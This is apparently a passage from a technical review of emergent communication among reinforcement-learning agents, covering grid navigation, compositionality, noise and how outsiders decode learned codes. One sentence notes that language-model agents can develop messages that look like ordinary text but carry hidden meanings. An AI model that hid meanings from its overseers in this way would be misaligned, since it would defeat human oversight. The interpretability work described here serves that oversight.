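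To find out what the messages contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the sequence of symbols from each episode. It predicted an item's score range, row and column better than chance. A second game tested whether agents could communicate about the past. Two items appeared at different times while the agents stood still, and the agents then had to collect them in the order they appeared. Agents could exchange messages only from neighbouring cells. Groups of three succeeded in 97.5% of episodes, and the classifier again did better than chance, this time at predicting when and where the items had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about things the receiver could not currently see and might never have seen.

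The classifier did better when the researchers replaced each symbol with the list of numbers that the receiver's network had learned for it. They think these lists encode more meaningful features. But a list looked up from a symbol cannot contain more information about the episode than the symbol does. The original version treated the symbols as the quantities 0 to 3, which forces a linear classifier to place symbol 2 between symbols 1 and 3. Any replacement that removed this false order could help, so a fairer comparison would give each symbol its own yes-or-no input.

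In a further test, communication raised the success rate. In episodes where both items had high scores, so that neither agent could easily guess which was better, agents with a communication channel succeeded 85% of the time. Agents trained without one succeeded 40% of the time, or 60% if they could see each other move.

### New learners

A new partner puts a different pressure on the code, because it has to learn the code from scratch. In a game with eight colours and four shapes, a student has to learn 12 meanings if each colour and each shape has its own symbol, but 32 if every object has an unrelated name. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested whether the more regular code is easier to learn. In their game, the teacher describes one of the 32 objects with two symbols, and the student picks it out of five. New students learned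 a handmade regular code much faster than versions of it with the messages shuffled among the objects.

The researchers then let teachers develop their own codes and replaced the student with an untrained one every 6,000 training rounds, using 50 students in all. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59, whereas with a single permanent student it fell to 0.51 over the same period. The difference is modest but reliable, since both figures are averages over 1,000 runs. The shuffled codes averaged 0.13, so most of the regularity was present even without replacing the student.

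More students at once did not strengthen the effect. The score stayed near 0.56 when ten students were replaced one at a time, but reached 0.59 when all ten were replaced together. Li and Bowling attribute this to the teacher's bonus for unpredictable choices. When the teacher's only student is new, success drops to about 20%, the bonus outweighs the remaining reward, and the teacher tries other messages. With nine experienced students left, success drops only to about 82%, and the teacher has little incentive to change them. New learners may therefore help partly by disrupting an established code.

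Chaabouni and colleagues studied the same question from the other direction, by teaching finished codes to new students. More compositional codes were easier to learn. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was about 0.87 for students with the same kind of network as the original and about 0.35 for students with a different kind. Like Li and Bowling's, this was an object game that involved no navigation.

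### Noise and limits on information

Noise can favour a regular code because such a code limits the damage from a wrong symbol. The two codes used earlier to compare the metrics illustrate this. Code A sends a goal's coordinates, *x* and then *y*, while code B sends *x* XOR *y* and then *y*. In this example, each symbol flips with probability ε, and the student decodes whatever arrives.

In code A, each flip makes one coordinate wrong, so the expected number of errors is 2ε. In code B, a flip of the first symbol alone makes *x* wrong, a flip of the second alone makes both coordinates wrong, and a flip of both makes only *y* wrong. The expected number is

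ε(1 − ε) + 2ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 3ε − 2ε².

At ε = 0.1, code A averages 0.20 errors and code B averages 0.28. Code A averages fewer errors whenever ε is below one half. But if only a completely correct answer earns a reward, the codes are equally good, because with either code every coordinate is correct only if neither symbol flips.

Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021) prove in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence* that, among codes that give every object its own message, exactly the compositional ones minimise the expected loss. This holds if the loss grows with the number of wrong attributes and the noise is not too strong. The proof also assumes one symbol per attribute, as many symbols as values, and a student that decodes perfectly. In their experiments, the student instead had to learn the code, and the teacher saw pictures of coloured shapes.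 Some noise still promoted compositionality, but the useful range depended on the networks and the pictures.

These were not navigation tasks, but the condition about partial success may often hold in a maze. A student sent to the right column but the wrong row can still search nearby, so a partly correct message has some value.

Another approach is to charge for information itself. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, trained agents to maximise

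λ_U · utility − λ_I · reconstruction error − λ_C · *I*(*X*; *C*).

Utility is success at the task. The reconstruction error measures how poorly a listener can recover what the teacher saw, *X*, from the message, *C*. The last term is the mutual information between *X* and *C*, so it penalises the teacher for making many distinctions. The three weights set how much each term counts.

In their method, the teacher's network chooses a region in a continuous space, draws a random point from it, and sends the learned vector nearest to that point from a fixed set. The messages are discrete, but unlike ordinary symbols they lie at different distances from one another. The random draw can select a neighbouring vector instead, so it is safer for neighbouring vectors to have similar meanings.

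Tucker and colleagues tested this in a simple form of navigation, in which a teacher names a landmark on an open plane and a student moves towards it. The agents learned faster when training gave more weight to reconstruction. Increasing the weight on the information penalty simplified the code but lowered the reward. The evidence for structure comes from a separate game about colours, in which distances between messages accounted for 97% of the variation in distances between colours, compared with 76% for ordinary symbols. As the penalty rose, neighbouring categories such as yellow and orange merged. The navigation test supports the claims about speed and simplicity, but not the claim that nearby places get similar messages.

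### Learning words before phrases

Recent work suggests that agents can also learn the parts of a code before combining them. In *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), agents first learn from groups of pictures that share only one feature. If the teacher has to describe a blue circle and a blue square with one message, the useful description is "blue". The agents store a vector for each such concept in a shared codebook. In the second step, they describe objects by combining these vectors.

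On a set of artificial objects with five attributes each, agents trained in this way identified every object in new combinations. Agents with the same kind of codebook but without the first step were right 25% of the time. On pictures of coloured shapes, accuracy was 99% with the first step and 26% without it. The first step alone was often enough, giving 100% accuracy on the artificial objects and 81% on the shapes before any training with combinations. It gave no advantage on pictures of two-dimensional barcodes, whose parts do not correspond to concepts (95% with it, 98% without).

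This result is strong evidence that the training curriculum works, but much weaker evidence that agents discover the parts of a code themselves. The researchers chose which concept each group shared, matched the number of vectors to the number of concepts, and set the message length to the length of the phrases. A similar curriculum for a maze might first show the teacher several goals in the same column and then several in the same row. The agents would probably develop words for columns and rows, because the designer had already chosen these as the parts.

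Agents can succeed without such parts, as they did in Talebirad and colleagues' object game with language models. The researchers varied how the agents stored what they had learned. With a public table of past successes, accuracy in the last 50 rounds was 83%, but topographic similarity was about zero. Agents that could see only the last 20 rounds reached 66% accuracy and a topographic similarity of 0.35, although three-quarters of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The receiver could often still pick the right object because it had only four candidates.

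An agent that can look up a list has less need for a rule, which fits Kottur and colleagues' earlier result that a compositional code emerged when they restricted the symbols and erased the informed agent's memory. But this comparison does not establish a general trade-off between memory and structure, because each figure averages only three runs and agents with a private notebook did no better than those with the 20-round window.

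### Do compositional codes generalise better?

Researchers usually want a compositional code because it should work for new combinations. A student that knows the words for "column 2" and "row 4" should be able to find the cell where they meet. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with objects of two to four attributes. They trained agents on 90% of the combinations, tested them on the rest, and compared each code's test accuracy with its scores on three compositionality metrics. Accuracy correlated significantly with at least one metric in only 4 of 141 settings.

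Accuracy on new combinations rose steeply with the number of possible objects (correlation 0.86), and codes that generalised appeared in settings with at least 625 objects. Kottur and colleagues' game had 64, which may partly explain why their agents did poorly on new objects.

Agents can generalise with messages that do not split into one symbol per attribute. One such code used three symbols for two attributes. The third symbol alone identified the first attribute in 89% of cases, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute in 68%. The first symbol carried almost no usable information by itself, but it resolved the remaining ambiguity in both attributes. The agents had learned a systematic code that the metrics only partly captured. The earlier code built from remainders is an extreme case, since it is perfectly regular but would score zero for positional disentanglement.

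The negative finding also has limits, since 90% of the codes that scored above 0.5 for positional disentanglement were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Only 11% of the codes that scored above 0.5 for topographic similarity were that accurate. Giving each position its own meaning thus seems nearly sufficient for generalisation, though not necessary, while using similar messages for similar objects doesn't guarantee it.

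*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) presents tasks in which a non-compositional code is at least as easy to learn as a compositional one and generalises at least as well. Which code is better depends on how the receiver must use the message. If a student only needed to know whether a goal's two coordinates were equal, code B would give the answer in its first symbol, while code A would require the student to combine both symbols.

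Later replies make the test harder. In the usual test, every value has already occurred in many combinations. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) proposed a test in which one value is almost unknown. With two attributes of 100 values each, the value 0 occurs in only three training examples, and the agents must then handle it in all its other combinations. Vithanage, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating language emergence by functional pressures*, report these results:

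| Agents | New combinations of familiar values | Combinations with the almost unknown value |
|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues' design | 91% | 0% |
| *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* | 98% | 42% |
| Vithanage and colleagues, rewarded for topographic similarity | 99.8% | 80.6% |
| Vithanage and colleagues, rewarded for few, strong links | 99.9% | 79.1% |

In the last row, training weakens all but the strongest links between attribute values and symbols. Both of Vithanage and colleagues' methods therefore push the agents towards structure during training, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues compared codes that had developed freely. Such a push can help even if the scores of freely developed codes do not predict how well those codes generalise.

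The table does not show how much of the improvement comes from structure, because Vithanage and colleagues did not run their own agents on this test without the added pressure. They did include that baseline for ordinary new combinations, where the gain was smaller, with average accuracy rising from 93–95% to about 99%. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small and is unrelated to compositionality, raised accuracy to about 97%, between half and four-fifths of that gain. The clearer benefit was speed, as agents rewarded for few, strong links reached their best accuracy in less than half as many rounds as the baseline.

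All of these results come from games in which the receiver reconstructs an object. The closest test in navigation is Wieczorek and colleagues' checkerboard test, where each unseen goal combined a familiar column with a familiar row. But the students could have succeeded by interpolating between neighbouring goals, without any knowledge of columns or rows.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents did worse on grids that differed from the one they were trained on. Groups of three succeeded in 96% of episodes on the original five-by-five grid, but only 64% on a seven-by-seven grid and 33% on a nine-by-nine one. Adding a single obstacle to the original grid reduced success to 53%. The agents understood one another's messages and had a partly regular code, but these tests changed the movement problem as well as what the agents had to communicate. To test the code separately, researchers could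 keep the grid the same and withhold a whole block of goal cells from training with messages, while training the student to reach those cells without messages. Every column and row would still appear in training, but the cells in the middle of the block would have no familiar neighbours.

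## Reading a learned code from outside and making it readable to people

Researchers can score a code, train a classifier on it or write a dictionary for it only if they know where the goal was when the teacher sent each message. They know this because they built the maze, but an outside observer may see only the messages and the student's moves. Cope and McBurney compare this observer to an infant listening to adults talk about things out of sight, and ask how much of the code the observer can work out. Other researchers avoid the problem by training agents to use messages that people can already read or easily learn.

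### Working out the goal from the walk

Cope and McBurney's observer sees a message and the moves that follow it, but not the goal or the student's position. The observer knows the room and assumes the student always takes a shortest path.

Suppose the room is open and four cells by four, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. After a certain message, the student moves right, right, up. It can only have started in column 1 or 2, and a student on a shortest path never moves away from the goal's column, so the goal is in column 3 or 4. By the same reasoning, the goal is in row 2, 3 or 4, which leaves six of the 16 cells. If the message names a single goal, the observer can combine this result with later episodes in which the teacher sends the same message:

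| Moves after the message | Possible columns | Possible rows | Cells left so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, up | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| left, down | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| up, up | any | 3, 4 | 1 |

The message means column 3, row 3. The observer can work this out only because the room has edges. In an endless room, the same moves could end in any cell. To be sure of column 3, the observer has to see one walk that starts in column 1 and another that starts in column 4. If the observer could also see where the student started, one complete walk would be enough.

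This method fails if goals share a message, as they did in Kajić and colleagues' experiments with three or four messages. Suppose one message covers two neighbouring goals, in columns 3 and 4. Three steps to the right imply column 4, a step to the left implies columns 1 to 3, and no cell fits both. A student that has to search a region also takes detours, which breaks the assumption that it follows a shortest path.

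### Classes of equally good strategies

A task usually has many optimal solutions, which Cope and McBurney sort into classes at two levels. Two pairs of agents share an environment-level strategy if their students make the same moves in every situation. Pairs that meet this condition also share a communication-level strategy if a one-to-one relabelling turns one teacher's messages into the other's. All the relabelled codes in the earlier proof therefore belong to one class. A teacher that sends "Go Up!" and one that sends "Go to tile 9!" belong to different classes, because four direction messages can't be matched one-to-one with 25 tile messages.

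Both teachers can lead a student along the same path, so a single walk does not reveal which kind of code a teacher uses. Several walks from different cells would help, because "Go Up!" is always followed by the same move, while the moves after "Go to tile 9!" depend on where the student is.

The number of optimal environment-level strategies can be enormous. An open five-by-five room has 400 combinations of student position and goal in which both the column and the row differ. Two moves are equally good in each, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, deterministic optimal strategies. The observer doesn't need to list them in such a simple room and can just check that every move brings the student closer to the goal. In a more complicated environment, the observer may have to consider only some of the optimal strategies, and Cope and McBurney warn that this can exclude the one the students actually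 use. For example, an observer who assumes that students always finish their vertical moves first will find no goal that explains "right, right, up".

### A network that decodes messages

Cope and McBurney also trained neural networks to make this inference in a five-by-five room:

1. A policy network that sees both the goal and the student's position learns to walk to the goal.
2. A second network learns how moves change the situation. Its predictions were 100% accurate, even when it built each one on the last.
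3. A decoder guesses the goal from the message alone, and the student's starting cell from the message and the moves.
4. The program simulates an episode from these guesses, using the student's real moves. At each step, it checks how likely the policy network would have been to make the same move.

The decoder learns to minimise −Σₜ log π*(*a*ₜ | ŝₜ), where *a*ₜ is the student's move at step *t*, ŝₜ is the simulated situation and π* is the policy network. The first two networks stay fixed at this stage. Training doesn't give the decoder the true goal, only a measure of how well its guess explains the student's moves.

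Training failed when a single model predicted both the goal and the starting cell. Such a model can predict a different goal for each walk, whereas a decoder that sees only the message must predict the same goal for every walk that follows that message.

The decoder settled on one answer for each of the 25 goals. It was exactly right for 12, one step off for 12, and two steps off for one. Picking a random cell for each message would give, on average, about one exact answer and about four within one step, including the exact one.

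The near misses may have the same cause as the endless-room problem. If the decoder places both the goal and the start one cell too far to the right, the moves between them stay the same. This error conflicts with the walk only when the student's true start is in the rightmost column, as it is in about a fifth of episodes, so training provides little pressure to correct it.

This was an easy test in several ways. The researchers gave each goal its own arbitrary message instead of using a code that agents had learned. The same policy network produced and interpreted the walks, so the decoder had an accurate model of how the student chose between equally short paths. Each episode had one message, and the two agents saw nothing in common, so a message's meaning could not depend on context. Cope and McBurney call the results preliminary and have not shown that the method works in more complex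 environments.

Real students also make mistakes, and under the strict rule a single wrong step can exclude the true goal. In their earlier paper, *Joining the Conversation* (2023), Cope and McBurney modelled the speaker as approximately rational, more likely to make better choices but still able to make worse ones. If the student's walk were modelled the same way, a step away from a goal would make that goal less probable instead of ruling it out.

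### Extracting rules automatically

An observer who knows what the teacher saw still has to find out which part of a message means what. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, present an algorithm for this. The researcher supplies a list of attributes, and the algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It groups the messages by the value of one attribute, such as the goal's column.
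2. Within each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, it treats their symbols as one pattern.
4. It discards positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since they distinguish nothing.

Codes A and B from the section on measurement show what the algorithm can find. In code A, which sends *x* and then *y*, the messages for *x* = 0 are 00 and 01, and those for *x* = 1 are 10 and 11. The first symbol is the same within each group and differs between groups, so the algorithm correctly links it to *x*. In code B, which sends *x* XOR *y* and then *y*, the messages for *x* = 0 are 00 and 11, which share no symbol in either position. The algorithm finds a rule for *y* but none for *x*. It can link code B's first symbol to a property only if the researcher adds "the coordinates differ" to the list. Vanderplaetse and colleagues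 call such derived properties hyperattributes.

They tested the algorithm on two picture games, with ten teachers and ten students in each. In the first, each image showed two simple shapes, with one in a certain direction from the other. In the codes they examined most closely, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed, and the other three described the shapes. Some messages indicated that both shapes were filled without identifying either. The algorithm found no rule for the direction, which suggests the agents had not learned to communicate it.

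The codes with the tidiest rules came from the shapes game, where students picked the right image only 24% to 36% of the time, depending on how the networks processed the images. In the other game, which used photographs, students chose correctly about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm still found between 12 and 25 rules per teacher. In one teacher's code, each rule linked a combination of symbols across all the varying positions to a single value, such as "skateboarding", which makes the code close to a list of names. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of structure, because if a value occurs with only one message, every position is constant and the algorithm counts the whole message as a rule.

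Composing new messages from the rules and sending them to the students would show whether the students use the patterns. Lipinski and colleagues ran this kind of test with their dictionary, but Vanderplaetse and colleagues did not run one with their rules.

To apply the algorithm to navigation, a researcher would have to list attributes such as the goal's row and column, the position of the walls and the best first move. If the teacher sends a message at every step, the list would also have to include the student's position and heading. Continuous messages would first have to be sorted into symbols. For Kajić and colleagues' messages, the algorithm could add little to the coloured maps, because each message is a single symbol with no parts to separate.

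An outsider could in principle use Cope and McBurney's decoder to infer the goals and then extract rules from them. But extracting a rule requires every message in a group to agree, so one goal in the wrong column could keep a rule from being found, and the decoder misplaced 13 of 25 goals.

### Giving agents human words

Researchers can also choose the words before training. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the sender played a game of picking out images and also learned to label images with their usual names. The agents communicated perfectly, and people could read many of their symbols as the matching labels.

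In *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*, Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) have a teacher agent send English messages to a student agent in a maze. The teacher sees the eight-by-eight maze, the goal and the student. Each message has up to four words from a list of 31, as in "Move up three blocks". The student sees only the message and responds with a series of moves, after which the teacher sends another message. The study used six mazes, and the goal was always in the same cell.

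The agents first learned separately, each with a handwritten program as its partner. The teacher's partner matched each message to the most similar sentence it knew and carried it out. The student's partner worked out the best route and described it in English. The researchers then put the two agents together, and afterward trained the student further on the teacher's messages.

| | Episodes completed, range over six mazes | Average rounds per episode |
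|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 55–77% | 59.5 |
| Trained teacher, handwritten interpreter | 89–96% | 10.5 |
| Handwritten instructions, trained student | 100% | 3.9 |
| Trained teacher and student, first meeting | 68–100% | 9.0 |
| The same pair after the student's further training | 100% | 2.8 |
| One agent that sees the maze | 100% | 3.0 |

The final pair did as well as a single agent, so using English did not reduce performance. But the table suggests that the pair may no longer have been communicating in English. The handwritten interpreter, which takes the teacher's words more or less at face value, as a person would, needed almost four times as many rounds as the retrained student. The student had probably learned what the teacher's messages meant in practice, including the faulty ones. In one example, the teacher told the student to move down one block, and the student went down and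 then left to the goal.

Eloff and Engelbrecht's measure of language quality can't detect this. They used BLEU, which compares the words and word pairs in a message with those in reference sentences. The pair scored 0.85, compared with 0.24 for random words. But the references were all the sentences that the handwritten program had produced over 10,000 episodes, whatever the situation, so "Move up three blocks" would score well even when the goal was below the student. BLEU therefore shows only that the messages look like English instructions, and the researchers did not test them on people.

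Messages made of numbers can also be tied to language. A language model can turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. If *m* is the agent's message and *e* is the embedding of a sentence that fits the same situation, training can minimise

task loss + λ(1 − cos(*m*, *e*)).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the second term rewards agents for matching the sentence. If λ is zero, the agents are free to develop a private code, and if it is very large, they imitate the sentences even when another message would be more useful. To translate a message, an observer looks up the sentence with the closest embedding. The result is always a fluent sentence, even when the message is not very close to any sentence, so the observer also needs to check the distance.

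*Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way conflict between performance, short messages and readability. Its agents learn compressed symbols, which training aligns with human concepts using examples from a language model. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents to describe what they observe in human language and to understand such descriptions. These agents did better than agents with emergent codes on various tasks, worked better with unfamiliar partners and were better able to interact with people. Readability therefore does not have to reduce performance, although part of the benefit may come from the descriptions, which also teach the agents what to notice.

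Even when messages use human words, an observer may want to check how the student understands them. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) offers a way to do this in grid-world navigation. Its student interprets a message by predicting what it will observe, including objects outside its current view. Researchers can turn the prediction into a picture and compare it with the words. This check is useful because agents built on language models can develop messages that look like ordinary text but carry hidden meanings, as Cope and McBurney note.

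### Symbols with a place in space

Symbols may also be easier to read if those with related meanings lie close together. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of the information-bottleneck method described earlier, represents each symbol by a prototype, which is a point in a continuous space. The teacher still chooses from a fixed set of symbols, but it sends the chosen symbol's prototype. Training adjusts both where the prototypes lie and when the teacher uses them.

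In their navigation tasks, the student moves on an open plane towards a landmark. The reward is negative and depends on the student's distance from the landmark, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Prototypes | Ordinary symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks, noisy channel | −124 | −201 |
| Nine landmarks, no noise | −65 | −66 |
| Nine landmarks, noisy channel | −100 | −132 |
| Landmarks in random places, no fixed set | −114 | −112 |

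The first result comes from better spacing, not from what the symbols mean. A message in that task has nine numbers between 0 and 1. Any two ordinary symbols differ in two of those numbers, so they are √2, or about 1.4, apart. Any two of the three prototypes can differ in six, which puts them √6, or about 2.4, apart and makes them harder to confuse.

Meaning does matter when there are nine landmarks in three groups of three. Under noise, prototypes for landmarks in the same group moved close together, leaving more space between the groups. The student then confused neighbouring landmarks more often, which reduced the reward only slightly, and went to the wrong group less often. The reward of −100 was close to the −96 that a pair earned with only three ordinary symbols for the nine landmarks, so the code had come close to naming just the groups. The structure came from a noisy channel combined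 with a reward that penalises small mistakes less than large ones.

With landmarks in random places, prototypes had no advantage over ordinary symbols, and unrestricted continuous messages did better than both (−98). But prototypes made it possible to send the student the average of two messages, which ordinary symbols don't allow. The student had never received such an average, yet it often went to the midpoint between the places it associated with the two prototypes. This is good evidence of structure because the student's behaviour followed the geometry of the messages.

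*SCALE-COMM* also draws messages towards a limited number of prototypes, each meant to stand for a recurring event such as "aisle blocked". In a simulated warehouse, the clusters matched the categories of the agents' tasks with a score of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.39 without the prototypes. The agents made 37.2 deliveries per episode, compared with about 35 for three other methods. In a separate goal-finding test, they needed about 120 steps, compared with 140 to 215 for four alternatives. Training took 77% longer and used 82% more processing power than the simpler methods did on average.

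However, the agents in *SCALE-COMM* do not explicitly pass messages to each other while they act. The prototypes therefore show how each agent represents its own situation and are weaker evidence about communication. The paper includes no test with people.

Tucker and colleagues did involve people, in a game with photographs of animals and vehicles. In one experiment, people wrote descriptions and agents had to pick the right image out of two, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training had used 100 labelled examples to tie the prototypes to the embeddings of class names. The agents were right 93% of the time with messages from their partner and 70% with people's descriptions. For kinds of animals and vehicles not seen in training, the figures were 66% and 56%. Ordinary symbols could not be used for this because no symbol exists for a new description.

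In the other experiment, people interpreted the agents' code, which this time had developed without any human language. Participants saw a plot of eight prototypes with English names and one without. They chose which of two images the unnamed prototype referred to, and were right 70% of the time. The choice was always between an animal and a vehicle, so they only had to judge which group the unnamed prototype was closer to. The reward had also encouraged this grouping by penalising confusion between an animal and a vehicle more than confusion between two animals. A similar test for navigation would show people a few messages labelled on a map and ask where an unlabelled one sends the student.
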